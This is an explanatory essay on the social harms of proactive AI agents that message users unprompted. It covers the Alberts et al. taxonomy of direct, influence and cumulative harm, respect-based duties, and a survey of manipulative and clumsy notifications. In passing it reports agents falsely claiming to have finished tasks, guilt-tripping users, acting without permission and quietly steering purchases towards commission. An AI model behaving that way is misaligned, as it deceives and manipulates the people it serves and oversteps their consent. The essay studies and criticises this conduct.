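# Social risks of AI agents that act without being asked, and how to reduce them

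## What proactive agents do and why interaction matters

A proactive agent is an AI system built on a language model that starts a conversation, offers help or takes an action without being asked at that moment. Ordinary chatbots respond only when the user types something. In the autumn of 2026, several technology companies released assistants that also act unprompted. These assistants read a person's email and calendar in the background, send a text when something there looks important, and prepare or carry out errands. People often value this, but an unprompted message can also upset the recipient, even when it is true and courteous.

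A fitness app might end the day with the message "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) uses this line to show how a remark can look positive and still come across as sarcastic or insincere. Even if the count is correct and the wording is cheerful and polite, someone who has spent the day in bed with flu may feel mocked, and someone who has struggled for months to exercise may feel even worse. The fault lies in how the message treats its reader, not in its content, so proofreading would not catch it.

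Proactive agents can notify, suggest, intervene or act, in increasing order of initiative. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, and proposes two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the agent pulls up the order and waits for approval before placing it. If the agent only pointed out that the calendar left no gap for dinner, it would be notifying, leaving the user to decide what to do. Offering the two meals is suggesting, because it gives the user a choice. If the agent posted in the chat of the meeting that was running late to ask whether everyone could stop for food, it would be intervening in something already under way, and other people would see it do so. If it ordered a meal without waiting for approval, it would be acting.

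Ranking proactive actions by danger, with notifications as the safest, is roughly right for money and lost data but a poor guide to embarrassment or hurt. A notification that appears on a shared screen at the wrong moment can do more damage than an unwanted noodle order.

The words "at that moment" in the definition also matter because most proactive help has some earlier permission behind it, and the agent still has to judge whether that permission covers a given message at a given time. A person who asks an assistant in March to watch the price of a flight has not asked for a text at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday in May, perhaps after they have cancelled the holiday.

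### The assistants on the market in late 2026

OpenAI took a step towards proactive agents in September 2025 with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that did research on its own and delivered personalised updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) opens with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". OpenAI reasoned that a chatbot which only answers is limited by what people know to ask for, and leaves the burden of the next step on them.

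OpenAI introduced dots a year later, describing them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot runs on a separate cloud computer and can browse the web, and its user can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. When its user is not giving it work, it reads through the connected apps for ways to help. OpenAI calls this proactive research and limits it to tools that can read but not change anything. According to OpenAI, the magic is in receiving finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, drew up the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

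On 28 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced a test version for some American subscribers in which a dot texts users, through their phone's ordinary messaging service, updates "that may be relevant for you". This is a low standard, and the agent decides what meets it. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one and opened them to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples. A dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. It finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user agrees. It spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange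 the shifts.

Google's Gemini Tasks mostly notifies users. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration*, describes a test version of Google's texting app in which the Gemini assistant can text first about price drops, parcel deliveries and upcoming subscription renewals, and can send a daily briefing. Users have to turn Tasks on first. The claimed benefit is modest and plausible, since people no longer need to keep checking a price themselves and they get the updates in an app they already open several times a day.

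Meta released its own assistant, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) calls the product a "proactive agent". At launch, paying subscribers in the United States could get access through a waiting list. The fullest account of living with these assistants is *Profoundly Proactive* by Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger who tested both Muse and dots. Both monitor the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, decide what to nudge the user about, and sometimes propose an action they could take. Muse also has a feed, which Siegler sees as a way to help users who don't know what to ask for.

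Agents have also moved into group conversations. The help pages listed under OpenAI's *ChatGPT* describe an assistant that organisations can set up in the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Users can reach their dots there too. OpenAI says that within the company, "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating." In November 2025 it had released group chats, in which up to 20 people could talk with ChatGPT in the same thread. This earlier product posed a harder social problem. *ChatGPT Group Chats Now Available Worldwide* (2025) explains that the model followed the conversation and decided from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Anyone could also summon it by mentioning it. OpenAI began retiring the feature on 9 July 2026.

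There is a serious case for proactive agents. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business when Pulse appeared, argues that the best human assistants understand a person's goals and act on them without waiting for instructions, and that until now only the wealthy could afford such help. Siegler points out that the chores these agents take on are rarely difficult, but they are tedious, so people put them off, sometimes until it is too late. An agent that reminds someone of a reply they owe by Thursday, or finds the one old email that answers a question, may save five minutes each time, which adds up. Proactive agents also help newcomers, who often cannot think of anything to ask of an assistant that can do almost anything.

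This testimony comes from companies with a product to sell and from an investor who enjoys using the products. It shows what the help consists of but not how often people want it, and Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) cautioned when Pulse came out that not everyone will. Siegler agrees that too many prompts will annoy people into switching a service off, and that suggestions that reveal too much knowledge of their lives can seem "creepy", though in early testing he found that Muse and dots kept the balance well. He also praises unprompted messages because they keep people using a service after the novelty fades. A company can therefore send the same text message both to help a user and to keep them as a customer.

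### Why one sentence can be kind or insulting

Pragmatics is the study of how context gives an utterance its meaning. It distinguishes utterances from sentences. A sentence is a well-formed string of words whose meaning any speaker of the language can work out without knowing who wrote it or where it appears. An utterance is something a particular speaker does in a particular situation, with words or even a gesture. Most of what it conveys depends on what the speaker and listener assume they both know, including the topic, facts about each other, and their earlier exchanges. Alberts and colleagues call this background a scaffolding that lets people convey far more than their words would alone.

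The step-count message shows how people use shared background to interpret what others say. A friend could send "0 steps today, well done!" to a patient whose surgeon has ordered complete rest, and the patient would smile, because both know that staying still was the achievement. If a running coach sent the same words to an athlete who had skipped training, the athlete would understand them as a rebuke. In each case, the recipient assumes that people congratulate one another on achievements and looks for one in the shared background. The athlete finds none and concludes that the coach must mean the opposite. When an app sends the message, it may have no information about what sort of day the user had, so the user has to decide whether the message is sarcastic or was generated without regard to their situation.

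Friendlier examples have the same weakness. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* reproduced a screenshot of a Pulse message that begins "Hey Aleks, your big trip is around the corner" and then offers a guide to Heathrow airport and dinner ideas. The message is thoughtful if Aleks is going on holiday, but the same words could be hurtful if Aleks is flying to a funeral, or could spoil the surprise if the trip is a secret from a partner who is looking at the same screen.

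An agent is more likely to misjudge the situation when it sends an unprompted message than when it answers a question, however well it writes, because it has less context. A person who asks a question has picked the topic and the moment, is looking at the screen, and wants a reply. An agent that speaks first has to guess all four. Alberts and colleagues therefore expected situational awareness to matter more once agents began making suggestions on their own. In 2024 they wrote that agents based on language models did not yet talk to people unprompted at times the system chose, but Dots and Gemini now do.

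Access to the inbox will prevent some blunders, since an agent could have found the surgeon's letter or the funeral notice and worded its message accordingly. But a kind remark relies on knowledge that both sides take to be shared, and an agent that has read someone's email may hold facts that the person never told it and does not realise it has. "Well done for resting after your operation" is tactful from a friend who sat in the hospital, but it could be alarming from software whose owner had forgotten connecting it to the inbox. Giving an agent more information can therefore cause the creepiness that Siegler warns of.

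### People respond socially to machines

Research that began in the 1990s under the name Computers Are Social Actors suggests that people can take offence at software, such as a step counter, even when they know it has no intentions. Its central finding, which Nass, Steuer and Tauber published in 1994, is that people apply ordinary human norms and expectations to technology even when it has hardly any human features. In one early study, people rated a computer's performance higher in its presence than in its absence, just as people are politely gentler about a colleague's work when the colleague is in the room.

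Alberts and colleagues stress that people treat interactive systems as if they had judgements and intentions, whatever they believe about the systems' inner life. They cite more recent interviews in which people complained of self-checkout machines that shamed them in public for failing to scan an item, and of a notification that congratulated them on something trivial. The participants knew that the machine and its designer might not have meant any offence, but they still described the system as treating them rudely or patronising them, because that was how it had felt. A social actor, in this sense, is a system that people experience as addressing them and treating them in a particular way.

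The 1990s experiments alone cannot establish how strongly people respond to software today. They used desktop computers when these were new to many people, and habits formed with an unfamiliar device may fade once everybody owns one. The checkout complaints are more recent, but they are people's own accounts of bad experiences, with no comparison group, so they show that the reaction occurs but not how common it is.

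There is reason to expect a stronger reaction to proactive agents than to a checkout. Alberts and colleagues name two things that push people towards treating a system as a social actor. One is human-like cues, such as speaking in the first person, expressing emotion, or taking on a familiar role like friend or therapist. They cite neuroscience research indicating that the more of these cues a system gives, the more strongly people tend to see it as human. The other is apparent agency, which a system can show by starting a conversation or reacting to events in its surroundings. They argue for this second claim only from plausibility and hedge it with "arguably", but it fits common experience. A tactless line in a text message is addressed to the person who reads it, unlike the same line on a web page they happen to come across.

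An agent's role and its history with a user also increase the potential for harm. A cold remark from a system that has been acting as someone's friend may well hurt more than the same remark from a search engine. It may hurt even more if the system has learned sensitive things about the person over many months and then seems to ignore or exploit them.

Dots combine nearly all of these features. They are colourful fuzzy characters that their owners can name, and they write first, in the same app where friends and family write. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced them as "an AI helper that always has your back", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and compared delegating to one with delegating to a chief of staff. People have firm expectations of a chief of staff, including that they know when not to interrupt.

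### What "helpful, honest, harmless" checks can miss

The best-known standard for good behaviour in language models is "helpful, honest, harmless" (HHH), which Askell and colleagues set out in 2021. As Alberts and colleagues summarise it, a helpful model does its task effectively and efficiently, an honest one is truthful and open about what it can do, and a harmless one avoids toxic, biased or misleading language. In a simple check, a human rater or another model reads the output and scores it against these criteria.

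The step-count message passes that check but still offends the user. It is honest, because the count is correct, and it contains no slur, stereotype or dangerous advice. A rater might even consider it somewhat helpful, since it reports a figure the user chose to track and adds encouragement.

A rater who sees only the message does not know that the user was ill, that the phone buzzed during a job interview, or that this was the fourth such message in a week and the user had asked twice for them to stop. Repetition is especially hard to judge because the harm comes from the series, and each message may be a harmless slip on its own. Some failures leave no text to score, such as staying silent when a warning was due, or changing the subject. Ratings that record what most people find acceptable also miss people for whom the usual phrasing is wrong, such as an older user who has been talked down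 to for years. Alberts and colleagues conclude that developers should also assess how a system treats a particular person in a particular situation and over time. Harm from such treatment, which may not be visible in any one output, is called interactional harm.

The criticism is stronger against the way the criteria are usually applied than against the criteria themselves. Humiliating someone in front of colleagues can count as harm, and a badly timed interruption is plainly not "helpful". A rater who had the calendar, the earlier messages and the user's past complaints could mark down the step-count message under the existing criteria. The rater would still need some account of considerate treatment, because judging by helpfulness alone encourages more help, and unrequested help sometimes offends.

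## The main classification of harms, and respect as the standard

The step-count message is one example in a larger classification of harms. Alberts and colleagues at Google Research identified three kinds of harm that can arise between an agent and its user even when the agent's wording is fine. They proposed respect, in a precise sense, as the standard for how an agent should treat its user. They based their argument on philosophy, healthcare practice, and psychological research into what people need from one another, and ran no experiment.

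### Three kinds of harm

Direct harm happens in the exchange itself, through what the agent says, does or leaves out. Overt harm includes swearing at the user, voicing contempt for a group, or tactlessly pointing out a weakness. Content filters are meant to catch much of this. Covert harm is harder to catch because the words look neutral or kind. The agent may change the subject just after the user has said something that mattered to them, or offer unneeded help, which implies that the user cannot cope. It may praise or pity an adult in the tone people use with toddlers, or call a trans user by a name they no longer use. The passive-aggressive step-count message is another example of covert harm.

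Few of these acts are harmful in every setting. Friends insult each other affectionately, and a compliment that pleases one person may annoy another. A developer therefore cannot deal with covert harm by listing forbidden phrases.

Harmful influence works through what the user goes on to believe or do. An agent may mislead by saying that a poisonous plant is safe to eat, or that it has finished a task it never did. False reports of finished work are a particular danger with proactive agents, since people rarely check on a task they did not start. A good record can make this risk worse. Alberts and colleagues point out that users are more likely to believe an agent that is right 99% of the time, even when it is wrong.

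An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. *Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis that develops the scheme further, gives the example of a user who has told an agent about a severe shellfish allergy. If the agent later recommends the lobster, it may be right that the dish is excellent, but the recommendation is dangerous because the user reasonably believes the agent has taken the allergy into account.

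The other form of harmful influence is manipulation, such as when an agent tries to make the user feel guilty ("Why are you ignoring me?") or asks for a favour as though it were a friend. Alberts argues that this can be wrong even when the aim is good, though the case is different for someone who knowingly signs up to be nagged into running.

Cumulative harm builds up over a relationship, from exchanges that may each be tolerable. The agent keeps making a mistake that the user has already corrected, or one exchange spoils another. In an example from the thesis, a user tells an agent that their father has died, and they have what feels like a caring conversation. A week later, the agent suggests gifts for Father's Day. The message is painful in itself and also makes the earlier sympathy look hollow.

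The thesis contains a revised version of the paper's table of harms. Alberts adds another kind of cumulative harm, in which the agent wears down the user's confidence through small acts of shaming, judging, giving orders and helping too much. Each act is too minor to complain about, and the user may never connect the effect with its cause. Dangerous advice now counts as misleading alongside false information, so the category covers the lobster example. The definition of direct harm is also stricter. In the paper, it was enough for the agent to cause the user a negative experience, but in the thesis the effect must be damaging overall to the person's wellbeing or self-image.

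### What other lists cover

Much of this was familiar by 2024. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) had catalogued 21 risks in six areas. It placed toxic language under discrimination and false statements under misinformation, and one whole area covered people talking to conversational agents. There, it warned that users may overrate a system that seems human, that such a system may get them to reveal private information, and that "female" assistants may reinforce stereotypes. In one of its invented examples, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the system replies by asking about the user's mood, which sounds friendly but gets the user to disclose how they feel.

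Weidinger and colleagues also cite research in which customers more readily accepted intrusive behaviour from service chatbots they found useful. If that holds for proactive agents, users could accept a good deal of intrusion from an agent that finds lost invoices.

Three of the five entries in the paper's table (overt offence, misleading and manipulation) were therefore already in the 2021 list. Alberts complains that earlier work barely considers harms from a lack of tact. The complaint is fair for covert offence and harm that accumulates, the two entries that matter most when an agent writes to the same person every day.

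*LCAM* (2026) also locates many conversational harms in the form and course of an exchange, and proposes checking a system's perceptual, semantic, affective, cognitive and ethical fit with its user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) divides relational harms by whether they damage the user's state of mind, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. It describes such harms as documented but not yet systematically characterised, so the 2024 scheme has not settled how to classify them.

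That scheme also leaves out harm to anyone other than the user. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) draws attention to people outside the conversation who never chose to deal with the AI, but whose relationships with the user suffer because of it. Proactive agents can hurt bystanders more abruptly. For example, an agent might help its user by correcting a colleague's figures in front of the team, which would humiliate the colleague.

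### Respect for persons

A list of harms does not explain what the harms have in common or what an agent should do instead. Alberts and colleagues turned to respect to explain both, partly because people already use the word when they complain about bosses, doctors or spouses who use or underestimate them. But the word is ambiguous, since respecting someone can mean obeying them, being kind to them, or thinking them strong enough to take blunt criticism.

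In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two senses of respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character, such as admiration for their honesty, and people have to earn it. Recognition respect is giving proper weight to some fact about a person in how one treats them. The fact may be a rank, so a soldier who salutes an officer they despise shows recognition respect without appraisal respect. Remy Debes, a historian of the idea, describes a moralised version in which the fact is that the other is a person, so everyone has an equal claim to it. Alberts and colleagues adopt this version, and from here on "recognition respect" refers only to it. A fitness agent need not admire a user's exercise habits, but it owes the same consideration to a user who walked 20,000 steps and a user who walked none.

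The standard governs how machines treat people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies Darwall's distinction to how people should treat AI systems, but the case for considerate agents does not depend on that.

The idea of giving proper weight to personhood is still vague, so Alberts and colleagues draw on several sources to make it more specific. Immanuel Kant held that one should always treat people as ends and never merely as means, because they are rational agents who can choose for themselves. Many ethicists have taken this chiefly as a demand to respect people's choices, and the best-known result is the duty to obtain informed consent. Others stress that nobody should treat a person as an object or a lesser being. The philosopher Adam Cureton describes how disabled adults experience such treatment. People speak to the carer instead of to them, use a slow, high, reassuring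 voice, finish their sentences, overpraise mediocre achievements, and rush in to help without asking.

The second reading matters because a message can be condescending even when the user has consented to it. For example, "Look at you, paying your own bills!" is condescending even if the user agreed to every notification the app sends.

Alberts and colleagues draw on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from particular people and their dependence on one another. They take from it the demand to attend to each person in their specific situation. Doctors and nurses apply the same idea as person-centred care. They try to understand how the patient sees things and involve them in decisions, instead of reducing them to a diagnosis. A general instruction to be polite is not enough, because it would produce the same sentence for every patient.

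The last source is self-determination theory, a psychological theory that Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. It holds that people have basic psychological needs to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. When the people and institutions around them frustrate these needs, their motivation and wellbeing suffer. The theory arose in opposition to behaviourist methods, which steer people with rewards and punishments. It predicts that a person who walks only to avoid scolding messages from an app will tend to stop walking when the messages stop, whereas someone who has come to value walking will carry on.

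Alberts and colleagues use the theory to base respect on things researchers can measure, rather than on contested claims about the inherent worth of human life. The evidence for the theory comes from decades of work in teaching, medicine, therapy and other fields where people deal with one another. Extending it to software that writes to people first is a reasonable inference, because people readily respond socially to machines, but direct tests would be better.

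The duties also match the theory only loosely. The theory's third need is for connection, while the third group of duties concerns self-worth, or treating what the user thinks and does as worth taking seriously. This substitution seems wise. An agent that tried to satisfy someone's need for connection would be offering itself as a friend. In several of the evaluations that Alberts reviews, support for connection also had only a small and statistically non-significant effect on whether people changed their behaviour.

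### The duties

Alberts and colleagues turn the standard into fifteen specific duties under three headings.

| Group | Duty | An invented breach by a proactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do not manipulate or unduly influence the user | "Your running club will be so let down if you skip today" |
| Autonomy | Let the user weigh options, ask questions and negotiate how the agent treats them | It texts one broadband deal with a "yes" button and no way to ask about others |
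| Autonomy | Do not act for the user without permission | It declines a dinner invitation because the week looks full |
| Autonomy | Do not reduce the user to a label or draw firm conclusions from past behaviour | "As a new parent, you'll love this", after one search for a christening gift |
| Competence | Explain what may bear on a choice, including the system's own limits | "I found the cheapest flight", after checking two airlines |
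| Competence | Wait for a request before giving extra help or explanation | It rewrites a paragraph the user is still drafting |
| Competence | Let the user negotiate how difficult the language is | It keeps sending tax summaries full of jargon after a request for plain words |
| Competence | Let the user write in the dialect they know best | It corrects the grammar of a message in Scots |
| Competence | Be professional, polite, accessible and clear by default | "heyyy bestie, rent's due" |
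| Competence | Do not talk down to the user with baby-talk, over-familiarity or excessive jargon, unless they ask for it | "Who's a clever girl? You renewed your passport!" |
| Self-worth | Remember personal sensitivities | It suggests restaurants for an anniversary after the user's divorce |
| Self-worth | Do not seem dismissive or uninterested | It answers news of a bad diagnosis with a parcel update |
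| Self-worth | Do not encourage harmful behaviour | It urges a run on an injured knee to save a streak |
| Self-worth | Express regret only if later conduct bears it out | It says "So sorry!" a fourth time for the same mistake |
| Self-worth | Give all users and groups the same individual attention | In a team chat, it answers the manager and ignores the intern |

Alberts and colleagues offer these duties as prompts for thinking about what an agent needs to take into account. They warn against treating them as a checklist, which companies can satisfy on paper. They also suggest having the model check its output against the duties, giving it a memory for what matters to the user, and giving people menus and profiles they can edit.

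They do not rank the duties, although some can conflict. A user with high blood pressure may want a reminder every Friday to order the saltiest pizza in town. Sending it encourages harmful behaviour, but refusing overrides the user's own choice. Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2026) offer some help in *Respectful Things*, which first appeared in 2018 and began this line of work. They describe four types of respect that a household device might show. The device can comply with the user's settings. It can behave well because behaving badly would obstruct its own ends, as when a company that profits from customers' data avoids driving them away. It can adjust, unasked, to the norms it observes in the home. Or it can look after the user's wellbeing for the user's own sake. They hold that this last type, care, should ultimately give way to people's ability to understand and influence their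 own circumstances.

Alberts is inclined to agree, and quotes the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from the Underground* on the right to desire something very stupid. The agent should probably send the pizza reminder without cheering the user on.

### The zero-steps message

Suppose again that the fitness agent sends "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" to a user with flu. On the first evening, this is direct, covert harm. On the fourth evening, after the user has twice asked it to stop, the harm is also cumulative. If the company had tested the message and kept it because embarrassed users walk more, the message would also count as manipulation.

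The message breaks duties in all three groups. It fails on self-worth because praising the user for nothing does not take their day seriously. Such praise is also one of the condescending habits on Cureton's list, so the message fails on competence. It fails on autonomy because it presents a firm conclusion based on sensor data, even though the user may have left the phone on the kitchen table all day.

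On the first evening, the agent would do best to send nothing and leave the zero in the app's chart for anyone who wants to look. Without "Well done!", the message "You took 0 steps today" still states a guess as a fact, and it now reads as a reprimand. "No steps recorded today" is more careful, but it is useless to someone who knows they were in bed.

A message becomes worth sending after several days without data, because the user may not know that something has gone wrong. It might read: "Your tracker has recorded no steps since Monday. You can reconnect it or pause your goal in settings." This wording includes no guess about why no steps were recorded, and it leaves the decision to the user.

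If the user replies that they are ill, the agent should believe them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) calls this respect for self-account, which means taking a user's description of their own situation as evidence rather than as a symptom of something else. The agent can say it is sorry to hear that, but it should also stop the daily messages until the user wants them back.

The duties determine most of the answer here, but the choice between silence and a neutral message depends on whether the message would be useful.

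### Objections to respect as a standard

Babushkina (2022), in *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?*, argues that a robot cannot itself respect anyone and can be respectful only when its dealings with people reflect the respectful attitude of the humans who design and operate it. On this view, the step-count message shows at most that somebody at the company did not think hard enough about users who are ill.

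Alberts and colleagues reply that Babushkina's account suits machines whose makers scripted every action. The makers of a language model cannot fully control what it will write, and users may feel disrespected regardless of what anyone intended. Van Kleek and colleagues had already distinguished having respect from showing it, and argued that a device can at least show it.

The two accounts are suited to different questions. We can find out whether the message hurt by looking at the message and the person who received it, but we have to look at the makers to decide who should answer for it. The makers are easy to forget when an account considers only behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people who see a system as human-like may hold it responsible for its actions, which takes attention away from its developers. Good manners can also hide a maker's bad intentions, since an agent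 could be tactful while steering its user towards shops that pay commission.

Developers can't plead ignorance for long. If a company learns from complaints that a message humiliates people and keeps sending it, the message conveys the company's attitude, even though a model chose the words.

A harder problem is that the paper's definition counts any negative experience as harm, which is too broad. A warning that a rent payment will bounce is unpleasant, and so is an honest answer to someone who asks whether their essay is any good. Some people also object to machines speaking to them in certain ways. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) quotes a participant who found it "very impolite and disrespectful" for an AI to question a human. That was one person's view, but if every such reaction counted as harm, almost no agent could start a conversation.

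An agent can also harm someone who doesn't feel harmed. A user who enjoys an agent's flattery and spends more than they meant to may have no complaint, and someone who has slowly lost confidence because of an agent may put it down to age. *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, 2019), a paper on robots that look after older people, distinguishes a person's dignity from their sense of dignity. The distinction is useful here because a user may not notice that an agent has wronged them, or may take offence when it hasn't.

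The thesis definition improves on the paper's because it no longer counts the bounced rent or the frank answer as harm, but does count the lost confidence if someone measures it. However, it grounds respect in psychology. If disrespect is wrong only because it damages people, then contempt that does no measurable damage is not wrong, a conclusion Kant would have rejected. The duties partly make up for this, because they forbid manipulation whether or not the user minds. A better test than hurt feelings would be whether the user would have fair grounds for complaint if they knew everything the agent had done and why.

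Respect may also be a difficult standard to apply across cultures. Alberts concedes that equal respect for all persons is something "we (in the Western culture)" tend to believe in. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) reviews criticism from bioethics that "respect for autonomy" fits badly with societies that see people as members of a community first. In Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, solidarity and good communal relations come before individual choice. Some bioethicists prefer "respect for persons", which covers both a person's choices and their ties to others.

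According to self-determination theory, the three needs work in much the same way everywhere. In support, Alberts cites meta-analyses in which the link between satisfied needs and wellbeing is consistent even between distant cultures. This is good evidence that people everywhere want to feel capable and in control of their lives, but much weaker evidence about which words will make them feel that way. Under the duties, an agent should treat its user as a capable equal, but a grandmother who expects deference from anyone younger may find an equal's tone rude. An agent that helps an elderly man choose a care home without involving his children may support his autonomy in Oxford but insult the whole family somewhere else. The needs may well be universal, but designers will have to learn how to meet them in each place, preferably from the people who live there.

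The duty to wait until the user requests extra help is the most awkward item on the list for proactive agents. Read literally, it would forbid an agent from texting a user that their train is cancelled. But the duty reflects a real concern. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) draws on psychological research in which people often welcomed help they had asked for, but could find unrequested help intrusive and threatening. Even when it is useful, such help may suggest that the helper thinks the recipient is incompetent.

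However, the duty appears under competence, which suggests how far it should reach. Rewriting somebody's half-finished email implies something about their writing, whereas telling a passenger that their train is cancelled implies nothing about their abilities, because they could not have known. The same group of duties includes communicating whatever may affect the user's choices, so an agent should speak up if a user with a shellfish allergy is about to order lobster. Permission given in advance should also count as a request if it covers that kind of help. A sensible version of the duty would let an agent volunteer facts that the user probably lacks, but make it wait before taking over, correcting or explaining something the user is already doing.

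Later work leaves more room for unprompted help. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025), which Keeling co-wrote, says that relationships with agents should benefit the user, show appropriate care and support long-term flourishing, as well as respect autonomy. An agent that never volunteered anything would do poorly at benefiting the user and showing care.

The duty to remember people's sensitivities creates a problem, because an agent has to collect sensitive information to fulfil it. Avoiding the Father's Day message means keeping a record that the user's father has died. Alberts and colleagues suggest that an agent store only what the user would most likely expect it to remember, or what would do the most harm if it forgot. That limit is sensible, but they also observe that merely feeling watched can make people feel objectified or controlled, even when nobody could identify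 them from the data. Users might still hate to see even a short list of their bereavements, traumas and insecurities.

Memory can also lead an agent to break the duty not to reduce people to labels. If a user mentions a spell of depression in January and the agent opens every conversation until June by gently asking how they are coping, it is treating the user as a patient. *Situating Vulnerability* explicitly rules this out, because respect forbids addressing a user as a case or a risk.

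Van Kleek and colleagues propose that a device should disclose little at first, and more as it learns whom its owner trusts with what. Their proposal concerns what the device tells visitors to the house, but the same caution would suit unprompted messages. A new agent could start by suggesting presents only when asked, since it would then not need to know whose father is alive. This approach does not work for the shellfish allergy, because the agent has to know about it before recommending any restaurant.

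## Why friendly remarks and unrequested help can offend

*Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2024) reports a survey that Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek ran in August 2022, before Alberts proposed respect as the standard for AI agents. The 80 respondents were adult smartphone users, mostly in Britain, Canada and Ireland. They gave examples of notifications, chatbots, recordings and self-checkout machines that had addressed them in ways they disliked, and explained why.

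Eleven of the 80 then turned on notifications for nearly every app on their phones and kept a diary for about a week. Whenever the wording of a message bothered them, they copied it down, described what they were doing at the time, and suggested an improvement. They made 125 entries in total, ranging from none to 24 per person. The researchers then interviewed all eleven and invited them to online workshops, where they discussed how other systems, such as a therapy chatbot or a robot carer, should talk to people.

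The study predates ChatGPT by three months, and its participants were mostly complaining about messages scripted in advance. The researchers asked only about bad experiences, so their percentages show what share of people or diary entries raised a theme, not how common a problem is. The figures also depend on how the researchers asked. Only 8% of survey respondents brought up software that mothered them, but the subject came up in six of the eleven interviews.

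### Manipulative messages and clumsy ones

Alberts and colleagues divide the complaints into two groups. A social dark pattern uses social cues, such as feigned sadness, to steer people in ways or towards goals they have not agreed to. A social anti-pattern is a social cue that upsets people because the designer made it badly or used it in the wrong context, without meaning to manipulate anyone. Software engineers already used "anti-pattern" for a common solution that makes matters worse.

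| Complaint | Group | Survey respondents | Diary entries | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on emotions | Dark pattern | 21% | 10% | 5 of 11 |
| Pushiness | Dark pattern | 26% | 20% | 1 of 11 |
| Mothering | Dark pattern | 8% | 5% | 6 of 11 |
| Passive aggression | Dark pattern | 6% | 0% | 0 of 11 |
| Tactless timing or content | Anti-pattern | 50% | 30% | 10 of 11 |
| Wrong tone for the role | Anti-pattern | 35% | 22% | 8 of 11 |
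| Obviously faked care | Anti-pattern | 39% | 15% | 5 of 11 |

Apps play on emotions by making users feel sorry for the software or bad about themselves. One respondent said they felt sad about "hurting" or ignoring an app, and objected: "I WANT to be able to ignore my phone and my stupid apps." Some companion apps take this tactic further by pleading with users who try to say goodbye.

Software is pushy when it gives orders, nags or shouts. A shopper complained that a self-checkout machine kept telling her to remove her bags the moment she had paid, which felt as though "she's shouting at you". Quieter messages can also be pushy. One participant disliked the sense of obligation created by a reminder from the language-learning app Duolingo to practise French, which ended "Got 3 minutes now?"

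Mothering is help or concern that leaves people feeling controlled. One respondent got phone reminders that bedtime was approaching and it was time to wind down. These could arrive when the respondent was wide awake or out having fun, and they made the respondent feel bad about not being ready for bed. A game company used the same concerned tone to get people to play, asking in a notification whether the user was stressed and suggesting a break to play the game.

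The evidence for passive aggression is the weakest. One respondent quoted Duolingo's "Hey it's Lily, Duo says you're ignoring him so he's sent me", but most people who used the term gave no example, and nobody recorded one in a diary.

The most common complaint in the survey was about tactless messages, which often contained nothing objectionable. One participant felt proud after climbing a mountain for the first time, then got a notification that they had reached 73% of the day's step goal. Another, who used to drink more than they liked, got a suggestion at three in the afternoon to order alcohol.

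Users complained when software's tone implied a role or relationship it did not have. An investing app annoyed one user with "well done" and "good job". Others disliked marketing messages full of emojis and teenage slang, or terms of affection from unfamiliar software. One participant said that kind of familiarity is something "you get over time".

Faked care bothered people even though none of them believed it was real. A participant whose app displayed "Hi, are you having a good day?" knew that everyone who opened it saw the same question. Several people, including one who said "I don't want to play make-believe", found such messages condescending because the sender seemed to expect them to believe the care was real or to enjoy pretending it was.

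In the survey, more people mentioned each of the three clumsy habits than mentioned any of the manipulative tactics. If AI agents produce a similar mix, many users would still be annoyed even if developers removed every attempt at manipulation.

The message alone isn't always enough to tell the two groups apart. The bedtime reminder could come from a designer who wanted to sound caring or from one who had found that guilt works. Alberts and colleagues therefore don't require a bad intention in their definition of dark patterns. They look at whether the user knew of and consented to the method and the goal.

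### How a helpful remark becomes an insult

One survey respondent disliked self-checkout machines for saying obvious things such as "don't forget your receipt!" The advice is correct, and a shopper who loses the receipt may regret it. The reminder can still insult shoppers indirectly, through what they infer from it.

A shopper who hears a recorded reminder to take their receipt may know that everyone hears the same recording, but they still hear it as addressed to them and look for a reason someone would say it to them in particular. Reminders are useful to people who might otherwise forget, so a shopper who already has the receipt in hand may conclude that the speaker thinks they can't manage a simple purchase. One respondent said of a machine that talks, "I can't help but think of it as a person".

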